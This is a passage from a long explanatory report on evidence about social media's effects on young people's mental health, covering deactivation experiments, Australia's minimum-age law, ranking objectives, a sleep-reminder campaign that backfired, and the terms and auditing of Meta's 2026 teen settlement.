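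Meta did not block all such research. Its staff worked on the election experiment with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. That experiment and Mercury found effects in the same direction, but outsiders cannot compare the size of Mercury's effect with other results because Meta did not publish the study. Mercury is therefore stronger evidence of how the company handled an unwelcome finding than of how much harm Facebook does.

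### When everyone else stays

Deactivation experiments remove one person from a platform while nearly all of their friends stay. The result can differ greatly from what would happen if everyone left. In this invented example, a teenager called Ana rates her mood out of 10.

| | Ana's friends use the app | Ana's friends do not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uses it | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Ana does not | 5.8 | 7.0 |

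If a researcher pays Ana to quit alone, her mood falls from 6.0 to 5.8, so the app seems good for her. If the whole school quits, her mood rises to 7.0. Both results are correct, but only the second helps a government decide whether to restrict the app for everyone.

The campus experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues found this reversal in what people say a platform is worth to them. TikTok users wanted $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. Economists usually measure a product's value by treating other people's use as fixed, so they would count the $55 as a benefit of TikTok, even though part of it compensates users for being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call the result a collective trap, because active users keep using a platform they would prefer didn't exist. Their study measured preferences, so it doesn't show how much anyone's depression would ease if everybody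 quit.

The college study comes closer to answering that, since Facebook reached whole campuses at once. It found an effect of 0.085 standard deviations, compared with 0.060 in the 2020 experiment. The difference may be due to the pressure of having every classmate on the platform, but it could equally be due to the students' age or changes to Facebook over 15 years.

### Australia's minimum age

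On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The rule should eventually provide a much better test of what happens when everybody leaves, but after three months most children had not left.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the country's online safety regulator, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law began and again in March and April. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using one at all, with or without their own account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The commonest reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

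Sleep quality, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change, but leaving social media could still have an effect that the survey could not detect. Suppose every child who lost an account improved by 0.111 standard deviations, the estimate for young women who left Instagram. The share of children with accounts fell by only about 10 percentage points, so the average across all children would rise by 0.011. With 803 children and eSafety's strict threshold for significance, and assuming a correlation of about 0.5 between each child's two answers, the survey could reliably detect only changes of roughly 0.12 or more, about ten times that rise.

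The survey also has no comparison group of children not covered by the law. Children reported doing more homework afterwards, for example, but the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time. A seasonal change in mood could likewise hide an effect of the law or be mistaken for one.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The law covers only the younger group, and the two groups should otherwise be nearly identical, so a sudden difference at 16 would suggest that the law had an effect. Among 408 adolescents, they found no clear difference at that age in either daily social media use or hours of use.

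Their study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which weakly suggests an effect. As in an A/B test, friends in the two groups also affect one another, which makes a jump in use at 16 harder to find. The study didn't measure mental health, so it can't show whether the law improves it.

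The pressure to join social media may be weakening. The share of children who agreed that those without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, a change that paying individuals to quit could not produce. eSafety warns that public discussion of the law may explain the fall better than the removal of accounts. The law may also have had an unwanted effect, as the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

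The regulator planned further surveys for the middle and end of 2026 and the end of 2027. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will survey young adolescents four times. Researchers will learn little about mental health from these studies unless the platforms remove far more accounts. In the weeks before the law took effect, only a quarter of the social media users in the study of 365 adolescents intended to stop.

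### The dispute among researchers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Jean Twenge, who studies differences between generations, argue that social media is a major cause of the decline in young people's mental health. They point first to timing. Braghieri and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Older people's mental health did not decline to a comparable degree, and young people used the new platforms most.

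Haidt and Twenge also argue that averages over all screen time and both sexes hide a much stronger link among girls who use social media heavily. The evidence from the colleges and the deactivation experiments supports their view without relying on correlations, as does an Italian study in which faster internet access increased mental disorders among young adults. They can also argue that experiments understate the damage, because the participants are mostly adults who leave for a few weeks while their friends stay, whereas the worry is about girls who spend their entire adolescence on the platforms.

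Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, is among the best-known critics of this argument, along with Orben and Przybylski. They point out that the correlations are small and probably arise partly because young people who are already struggling use social media more or differently. Many other things changed after 2008, including the economy and how readily doctors screen for depression, and mental health did not worsen in the same way in every country. The fact that social media use and mental health problems rose together is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

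Some experiments also support the critics. Przybylski and colleagues (2021) asked people to give up social media for a day in three field experiments with about 600 participants, and found no measurable benefit. The critics can also fairly say that the largest experiment found an effect too small for most people to notice. Odgers fears that blaming phones will draw attention and money away from treatment and from other causes of distress, such as poverty and violence. Some isolated teenagers also find support online that they can't find at home.

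The two sides agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Both accept that many young people are in distress, that average correlations are small, and that effects differ greatly between people. Later research by Orben and Przybylski found periods of greater sensitivity, around ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, when heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later. Odgers agrees that the platforms need considerable reform. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, a review (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026), also links risk less to total screen time than to compulsive use, harmful content and the adolescent's vulnerability.

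The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of the decline in young people's mental health social media explains. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, under assumptions they call relatively strong. That would make Facebook a major cause, but other causes would account for about three quarters of the rise. In the 2020 experiment, the benefit of leaving Instagram for people aged 18 to 24 was about 17% as large as the decline in that age group's mental health since 2008. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline, because the effect on individuals who leave for five weeks is not comparable with a change across a whole age group over 15 years.

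There is enough evidence to say that Facebook has harmed some people's mental health and that leaving it helps adults slightly on average. But we can't reliably estimate the harm to 13-year-olds, because the best experiments included almost none of them, even though the public debate has centred on them.

### Platform, ranking or feature

Separate comparisons are needed to test whether social media, its algorithm, or a feature such as endless scrolling causes harm. People often treat evidence that social media as a whole is harmful as evidence against the algorithm or the feature.

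| Question | Comparison that would answer it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does social media cause harm? | People or communities with and without it | The college study and the deactivation experiments |
| Does the ranking algorithm cause harm? | The same platform and friends, with posts ranked differently | Facebook's six-month survey in 2018, which found no average difference in well-being between two rankings |
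| Does one feature cause harm? | The same platform and ranking, with the feature on or off | Companies run thousands of such tests but rarely publish effects on health |

Early Facebook shows why the answers can differ. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on the college study, notes that the service had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content. Students' mental health got worse even though no recommender system was choosing posts to hold their attention. If seeing other people's social lives did the damage, switching to a chronological feed might remove very little of it. A modern ranking algorithm may add harm of its own, for example by showing more extreme dieting videos to a girl who paused on one, but the college study can't show whether it does.

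The deactivation experiments can't separate these causes either, because closing an account removes friends, ranking and notifications together. They also compare an app with whatever replaces it. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, so the benefit must come from some difference between Instagram and those apps, not from less time on their phones. The experiment can't identify which difference.

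This gap matters in court because plaintiffs blame specific features, such as autoplay, while most published research is about whole platforms. A jury can use internal documents and a plaintiff's history to infer that a feature contributed to the harm. But companies could measure a feature's effect directly if their A/B tests recorded sleep and mood as well as watch time.

### How much evidence to require

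The right standard of proof depends on what happens if the decision turns out to be wrong. Let p be the probability that a product feature is harmful, B the net benefit of removing it if it is harmful, and C the net cost of removing it if it is harmless. Removing it is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a company is considering turning off autoplay after midnight for users under 16. If autoplay is harming their sleep, the change does 9 units of good. If it is not, the inconvenience does 1 unit of harm. The company should act once it thinks autoplay is more than 10% likely to be harming sleep. A ban on accounts might also do 9 units of good if social media is harmful, but 6 units of harm if it is not, because some teenagers would lose contact with relatives or the only people they can confide in. The threshold for a ban is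 therefore 40%. These values are guesses, but writing them down makes people argue about the harm each measure could do instead of whether the science is "settled".

Doubt about the size of the harm is therefore a weaker argument against a small, reversible change than against a ban. The medical editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) calls for evidence behind age limits, while Barnes and colleagues describe recent laws as consistent with the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before they have proof. A government can act before it has proof and still gather evidence if it designs the law to produce it. Australia surveyed children before its age limit began, but the limit took effect across the whole country on one day, which left no similar children outside the limit for comparison.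 Starting a few months earlier in some states than in others would have allowed a comparison like the one Facebook's spread across colleges created by accident.

Britain announced similar plans for under-16s in June 2026 and could still introduce them in phases this way. Companies can do this more easily, by giving a safer design to randomly chosen towns first. But if a company expects regulators to wait for proof, it benefits from leaving studies unfinished. Regulators could weaken that incentive by announcing in advance that if a company ends a study after an unfavourable early result, they will treat the harm as real until a better study shows otherwise.

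## Changing the objective and the product

A company that thinks its product is probably harming people can change what its ranking system optimises, or keep the ranking and change the product around it, for example by adding a time limit. A new objective affects every user without anyone having to find a setting, but it is still a proxy and can go wrong like the old one. Product changes are easier for outsiders to check, though some of the most popular ones hardly affect how people use the product.

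### Ranking by what people say they want

The most direct alternative to counting clicks is to ask a small sample of users a question about a post, such as whether they want to see more like it. The platform trains a model on the answers to predict what any user would say about any post, then adds that prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight.

Whether anything changes depends on the size of that weight. In the earlier example, a photo of a friend's dog scored 0.25 and an insult aimed at a politician scored 0.64, because each comment counted as much as 15 likes. Suppose the software predicts a 70% chance that the user would say yes to more posts like the photo, and a 30% chance that they would say yes to more like the insult.

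| Weight on the survey answer | Photo's score | Insult's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.24 |

At a weight of 0.5, the insult would still rank first, even though the company could truthfully announce that it ranks posts by what users say they want.

Many platforms already use such predictions and have found that doing so can improve retention, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They describe current use as minimal, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks and so harder to predict.

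Their own study tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because the same person rated both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results.

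| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the newest-first one. For political tweets, people's behaviour therefore contradicts their answers. For tweets as a whole, the engagement ranking did slightly better than the newest-first one, so a platform that stopped using its engagement data would probably lose something users value.

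Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether that person wanted to see them (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the ten highest. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's, and readers felt happier reading it. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking tweets by what people say they want to see may therefore make a feed more polite but also more one-sided.

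In the simulation, many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

No platform has shown this feed to anyone. A real feed would also draw on thousands of posts, while this one drew on only 20, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study also doesn't cover compulsive use. Questions about individual posts don't measure when a person would want to stop, and someone may want to see every video in a feed and still regret having watched 200 of them.

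### Using better signals from behaviour

Some kinds of engagement reflect what people say they value better than others do, so a company can improve its objective without surveys by changing the weight it gives each kind. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier. The study measured alignment as the correlation between the ranking of a person's stated values and the ranking of the values expressed in posts, from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect agreement).

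Posts available from the accounts people followed correlated with those users' values at 0.30, while the posts the algorithm amplified correlated at −0.15. Likes and reposts aligned well with users' values, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. The correlation for replies was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats, apparently because people often reply to argue. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

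The evidence for cutting that weight is thin, although it looks like an easy fix. Only 961 of the recorded engagement events had labelled values, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share holds for the labelled events, the figure for replies is based on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues also say that researchers still need to test whether replies cause the misalignment.

The evidence on quality signals covers longer periods. Facebook's two-year test and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos suggest that ranking by quality can reduce activity in the first weeks but recover it later. Neither company reported whether users were healthier.

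### Reranking with a language model

Surveys and weights both require the company to turn what it wants into a number. A language model can instead take an instruction in ordinary words, read a description of each candidate video and reorder the list. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,848 viewing sessions from 97 American YouTube users. Each session contained ten videos the user had watched and the 30 that YouTube recommended next.

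Three language models reordered the 30 recommendations under two instructions. One called only for the best match to the person's viewing history. The other also called for a wider range of topics and political views, and for ranking conspiratorial or extreme political videos lower.

With the first instruction, the lists matched people's interests better than YouTube's own order did, but they were politically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. The third model did not, probably because its developer had trained it to be cautious about partisan requests. The second instruction substantially reduced the problem with all three models. Its lists were less relevant than those produced by pure personalisation, but still more relevant than YouTube's.

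These results are promising for a few extra sentences of instruction. But no user saw the new lists, so nobody knows whether people would have watched more, watched less or left. The harm was also hard to measure. The software that identified conspiratorial or extreme videos caught 88% of those human reviewers had identified, but the reviewers agreed with only 62% of its flags.

A video app's developer could write a similar instruction about health, such as "Avoid showing a teenager many dieting videos in a row." The language model's interpretation of that sentence would then be the proxy, and the company would have to test it like any other proxy.

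### Why retention can still reward compulsive use

Managers who accept that clicks are a poor objective often propose long-term retention instead, reasoning that people don't keep returning to something that is bad for them. Retention does penalise misleading thumbnails and other tricks that users tire of. It also suits the business, because a user who stays for years sees more advertisements than one who leaves. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms try to maximise use because they depend on advertising revenue.

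But people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. Suppose a company tries two designs on 1,000 people each.

| After a year | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the app | 900 | 880 |
| Want to stop and can't | 60 | 10 |
| Using the app as much as they want to | 840 | 870 |

Design A does better on retention, although design B has more satisfied users and far fewer compulsive ones. Running the test for longer could make this worse, since the habit model from the Digital Addiction experiment implies that each month of heavier use makes the next month's use more likely. Milli and colleagues mention a method that uses the timing of users' return visits to separate lasting value from impulse. It may help with people who come back within minutes, but a habit can last as long as an interest.

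The company could subtract a penalty for every compulsive user, but it would have to choose the size of the penalty, and a large enough gain in retention would still outweigh it. A safer rule is to optimise retention only among designs that keep compulsive use below a fixed level:

maximise R subject to H ≤ H₀

Here R is retention, H is the share of users who want to stop and can't, and H₀ is the highest share the company will accept. If H₀ is 2%, the company can't choose design A, however many people it retains. The company could check the limit each year with a holdout group.

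This rule will sometimes cost money. Better ranking can earn back its cost, but people also see advertisements during the time they spend on an app against their own wishes, so ending compulsive use will lose some of that revenue however well the new objective is designed.

### Prompts, limits and other tools

Changing the product avoids the problem of finding a better objective. Changes range from a message the user can dismiss to a lock only a parent can open, and the evidence suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

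TikTok's 60-minute prompt is one of the weaker changes. It cut teenagers' average use by about a minute and a half a day, or 1.4%, and a teenager could continue by entering a passcode. The documents that reporters read in 2024 suggest that reducing use was not the main purpose. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and the company measured the tool's success partly by whether news coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok also showed videos encouraging people to take a break, which an executive described as a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

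In the Digital Addiction experiment, the limits that participants set for themselves cut use by 16%. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants couldn't give themselves more time on the same day. That delay is a plausible reason the limits had a larger effect than TikTok's prompt. Another is that the participants were adults who had joined a study about their phone use, while TikTok gave its prompt to teenagers who hadn't asked for it.

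Some people consider any such limit paternalistic because a company or government is deciding how adults should spend their time. Limits that users choose largely avoid this objection, since anyone who is happy with their use can choose not to set one. On average, participants in the experiment were willing to give up money to keep their limits. A company that offers only limits that users can dismiss at once is withholding the kind that people with a self-control problem would find useful.

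Removing features has had mixed results. Facebook's notification experiment suggests that sending fewer notifications can reduce use at first and increase it later, so the change may be good for users without reducing compulsive use. Facebook also tried hiding like counts on Instagram, which seemed likely to reduce unfavourable comparisons between teenagers. Employees told Zuckerberg in 2020 that overall well-being had not changed, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the documents Haugen copied.

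*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which leaving Facebook or switching to a chronological (newest-first) feed cut use and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%. But a chronological feed also removes useful filtering, which is why Facebook users who received one in 2020 saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The American privacy group EPIC proposes a middle option in which platforms could personalise everyone's feed by default using only the preferences people have expressed, and adults could opt in to an engagement-based feed. The Twitter study suggests that feeds based on expressed preferences might be calmer but more one-sided.

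### The sleep reminders that increased late-night use

In their own study, Luo and colleagues examined a campaign that seemed very unlikely to do harm. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The company tested the campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022 by randomly assigning 10% of its users to it and leaving the rest with the ordinary feed. The researchers then studied 100,000 people from each group.

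Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the company added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for users in the campaign group, which made the videos more likely to appear. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. In the campaign group, 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, who came across the videos without any bonus.

Late-night use in the campaign group was 14.75% higher than in the comparison group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. At the platform's average of 1.8 hours a day, the increase in total use is a little over two minutes a day, more than TikTok's prompt saved. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. If the whole difference came from those who received one because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

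Late-night use remained 3.6% to 6.9% higher over the eight weeks after the campaign ended. Total use was about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. People who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. showed no change, which is what we would expect if the bonus caused the increase.

Luo and colleagues explain the result in four steps:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it received little data that could correct the mistake.
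2. The bonus put a celebrity video in front of these users, and they responded well to it.
3. Their responses became training data, and the recommender changed its estimate of what they liked.
4. After the bonus ended, the feed suited them better than before, so they watched more, including late at night.

The model behind this explanation also accounts for why ordinary use had not corrected the mistake. Let m be the recommender's estimate of how much celebrity content suits a user, θ the amount that really does, and ω the weight it gives to new evidence. On average:

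new estimate = (1 − ω)m + ωθ

The recommender changes the feed only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold, because updating has drawbacks. Suppose m is 10%, θ is 50% and the threshold is 10 points. Ordinary use provides weak evidence, with an ω of 0.1, so the estimate moves to 14% and the feed stays the same. The campaign provides stronger evidence, with an ω of 0.5, so the estimate moves to 30% and the recommender changes the feed.

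The company randomised who received the bonus, so the campaign almost certainly increased use and changed what people saw. The researchers had to infer how it changed what people saw, because they couldn't observe the recommender's internal model of a user and nobody ran the campaign with the learning switched off.

Their best evidence is the pattern of changes in the feed. The kinds of video that gained the most in the campaign group, such as games and anime, were those that had tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos before the experiment. News, books and cars lost ground. The shift lasted for weeks, longer than it should have if the reminders had merely been a novelty. Users also became more likely to play what the feed offered in almost every category. If the reminders had acted as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been mainly in related videos. Time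 spent on live streams, which the short-video feed does not control, did not change, so the campaign probably didn't make people fonder of the app as a whole.

Other details fit less well. The changes in the feed were tiny, with celebrity entertainment rising from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.06%, and games from 3.92% to 4.07%. It is hard to see how this could keep people up so much later unless the recommender also became better at choosing videos within each category, as Luo and colleagues suggest. They also expected the feed to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance. Cause and effect could also run partly the other way, if people who were awake later for some other reason watched more games and anime and the recommender responded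 by showing them more of both.

A further experiment could settle the question. The company would send reminders to two random groups of users and keep one group's reactions out of the training data. If late-night use rose only in the other group, the cause would be training on that group's reactions.

Until someone runs that experiment, a company can, as a precaution, put the reminder in a plain message outside the feed, where it doesn't compete with videos or train the recommender. It can also keep monitoring late-night use for two months afterwards. A company that judged this campaign by how many people saw a reminder would have called it a success. The study didn't measure sleep, so any harm to users' health is unknown.

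### The Meta settlement as a specification

Meta's August 2026 agreement with the states is an unusually useful example because most of its remedies are specific enough to check. The table compares the main terms for users under 18, as Meta (2026) describes them, with the available evidence.

| Term | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours in total across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent agrees to turn it off | Limits that adults set themselves cut use by 16% |
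| Night block | No access to the feed, stories or short videos from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | Heavier late-night use goes with problematic use, but this doesn't show that a block helps |
| Pauses | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | TikTok's 60-minute prompt cut use by 1.4% |
| School hours | No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., with some exceptions | Fewer notifications reduced use at first in Facebook's experiment, then increased it |
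| Feed option | Teenagers can choose a feed without personalisation, and parents can require it | Chronological feeds reduce use, but can show more posts from untrustworthy sources |
| Autoplay option | Teenagers can turn autoplay off, and parents can require it | Companies rarely publish tests that measure health |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Instagram's trial found no change in overall well-being |

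The daily limit and the night block are the most promising terms, because a teenager can't dismiss them with a tap. But none of the evidence comes from a limit like the daily one, which applies to teenagers and needs a parent's consent to remove. The feed and autoplay terms are probably weaker than they look, because they are optional and rely on people who have trouble stopping to find a setting and choose a less absorbing app. Meta will at least remind teenagers periodically about the feed option.

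The hours of the nightly block matter as well. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommends 8 to 10 hours of sleep for teenagers. A 14-year-old who scrolls until the block begins at midnight and gets up at 6.30 for school sleeps six and a half hours at most. The two-hour daily limit doesn't help if she uses the app only between 10 p.m. and midnight. The settlement does reduce one source of disturbance before midnight. Notifications stop from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office.

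Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit, the night block and the silencing of notifications in school hours. This addresses a serious objection to limits, that they take away benefits along with harms. A teenager in distress at 2 a.m. can still write to a friend. But in the 2018 survey, Facebook users with problematic use sent more messages than others, so some of them may find messaging hard to stop.

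Teenagers can also evade the limits by giving a false age or opening a second account. Meta has agreed to count time across accounts when it detects that they belong to one person, and to improve the software that identifies teenagers who claim to be adults. The Massachusetts office says that users won't have to submit government identification. That protects privacy but makes it more likely that teenagers will be mistaken for adults and adults for teenagers. Australia's experience suggests that evasion could be widespread if the checks are weak, since most children there who had accounts kept them in the first months of the ban.

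*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, who called the agreement imperfect but welcomed its default protections and time limits. Other observers objected that the states had obtained concessions that would have been found unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them. This is a legal version of the complaint about paternalism, and it is stronger here than for limits people set themselves, because the state is involved and the feed contains speech. Parents make the final decision on the daily limit, which weakens the complaint but doesn't remove it.

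### Tighter limits if rivals join

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The deactivation experiment before the 2020 election largely supports this. People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent nearly all of it that way. Both groups still felt slightly better on average, so a limit on one company's apps can be worth having even when the time goes elsewhere. Meta's argument is strongest for sleep, since a teenager who switches from Instagram to TikTok at midnight is just as awake.

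The settlement therefore contains a clause that tightens Meta's limits if its competitors accept similar ones.

| | Now | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |

The longer night block is a large improvement because it leaves room for nine hours of sleep. The new daily limit is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each app separately. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day, but one who divides two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing. With one-hour limits on TikTok and YouTube too, a teenager could still spend four hours a day on the four apps.

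About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and each paying the states a matching sum, with half tied to each company's payment. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) adds Snap to the companies that must adopt the measures, though only the larger platforms would have to pay.

This kind of conditional promise makes sense when companies would all accept a limit but none wants to lose users by going first. But it gives the rivals little reason to agree. As long as YouTube and TikTok stay out, they avoid the payments, keep their own teenage users at night and gain some of Meta's. The clause does give the states a strong reason to pursue them, because success could bring in roughly $16 billion from the three companies together. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes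 James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, as saying Meta's decision proved that "the prospect of paying real money works". If he is right, lawsuits are more likely than the clause to bring the rivals in.

The clause also means that whether a 14-year-old gets the longer night block on Instagram depends on a decision by TikTok. Meta could have adopted the longer block alone. Its reason for waiting is partly sound, because people readily switch apps, and partly commercial.

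There are no results yet. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the first payment was due within 30 days of the settlement taking effect, and by 26 September, so the settlement took effect around 27 August. Counting from then, Reuters' timetable gives Meta until late December 2026 to offer the non-personalised feed, until late February 2027 for most other terms, and until late August 2027 for the main age checks.

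The gaps in the agreement may help researchers find out whether it works. Florida did not join, and Meta says the changes will apply in participating states and territories, although Reuters calls them nationwide. If Meta leaves Florida out, researchers could survey teenagers there and in neighbouring Georgia about their sleep before February and again a year later. They would have to start soon, because the first survey must be finished before the limits are in place.

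## Outside checks: audits, data access and law

Meta itself will build its new limits on teenagers' use, and it holds most of the data that could show whether they work. Companies have similar control over every earlier step. They can write a vague hazard list, choose a lenient questionnaire or end an experiment early, and outsiders may never find out. Audits, data access and legal duties make this harder.

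### Why a company may not look for harm

Fixing a harm can reduce revenue. In the Digital Addiction experiment, self-control problems accounted for about 31% of the time participants spent on the apps. If advertising revenue were proportional to time spent, removing all of that use would cut revenue by nearly a third. The Meta settlement costs the company less than 1% of its revenue each year, so a manager who considers only revenue might well prefer to risk the lawsuit. The comparison is crude, because the participants were adults and nobody expects a company to remove every unwanted minute.

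Research can also become evidence in court, so a company that had never surveyed teenagers about feeling addicted would have had less to hand over to the states' lawyers. In September 2025, former Meta virtual reality researchers told the US Senate that company lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects after Frances Haugen's disclosures. Documents they gave Congress describe how staff could limit the risk by involving a lawyer, so that legal privilege might keep the work out of court, or by writing up their findings more vaguely. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 such studies on social issues since the start of 2022.

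An invented example shows how these incentives combine. Suppose fixing a harmful feature in an app would cost the company $200 million in revenue. If the company never studies the feature, there is a 20% chance that a court will make it pay $500 million. If it studies the feature and does nothing, the study becomes evidence, so the chance rises to 60% and the payment to $1 billion. An outside check raises the chance to 60% if the company hasn't studied the feature, and to 90% if it has studied it and done nothing.

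| What the company does | Average cost without an outside check | Average cost with one |
|---|---|---|
| Never studies the feature | $100 million | $300 million |
| Studies and fixes it | $200 million | $200 million |
| Studies it and does nothing | $600 million | $900 million |

Without the check, ignorance is the cheapest choice. If F is the revenue lost by fixing the feature, L the payment and q the chance that outsiders discover a harm the company never studied, ignorance costs less than a fix whenever qL is less than F. An outside check raises q, and a law that punishes companies for failing to look raises L. The example leaves out some good reasons to do research, such as the value of a reassuring result in court and many employees' wish to know whether their product hurts people.

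### What each check can see

| Check | What it can see | Who pays | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under a settlement | Internal data, systems and staff | Usually the company | State lawyers go back to court |
| Yearly audit under EU law | Whatever the auditor needs to judge compliance | The company | The company makes changes or explains why not |
| The European Commission | Documents, data and explanations it demands | The largest platforms, through a yearly fee | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue |
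| Approved researchers | The particular data they applied for | Universities and research funders | Publication |
| Test accounts | What a feed shows to an artificial user | Charities, newsrooms and universities | Publicity |
| A lawsuit | Documents and testimony that a court compels | Plaintiffs' lawyers or taxpayers | Damages or a court order |

Who hires and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. According to their 2013 paper, these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed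 several things at once, so payment may explain only part of the result.

### The auditor in the Meta settlement

Section III of Meta's agreement with the states sets out how an auditor will check Meta's compliance. Bansal and Hendrix explain that Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. They had until about 26 October 2026, 60 days after the judgment took effect, to choose one.

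Olaizola Rosenblat, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, calls this the first time that someone other than Meta will choose who examines its product design. That slightly overstates the auditor's independence, since Meta can reject a candidate, but the arrangement is still stronger than letting Meta choose alone.

The auditor can question Meta's staff and inspect its systems, records and raw data. Access to raw data matters because a summary can be accurate but still misleading. Suppose 1,000 teenagers have 1,200 accounts between them, and each account is used for 90 minutes a day. Meta could truthfully report that the average account is within the two-hour limit. The auditor could see in the raw data that 200 teenagers have two accounts each and spend three hours a day on the apps.

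The agreement also protects employees who talk to the auditor. Haugen had to copy documents in secret, but an engineer who notices that the night block fails on some phones can tell the auditor, who has the authority to check.

The auditor reports every year to the states' committee and publishes a summary. If Meta breaks the terms, the states can ask a court to enforce them. MLex, a news service on regulation, calls the auditor the settlement's "key enforcement pillar", because the auditor will work with the committee to decide whether Meta is keeping to the terms.

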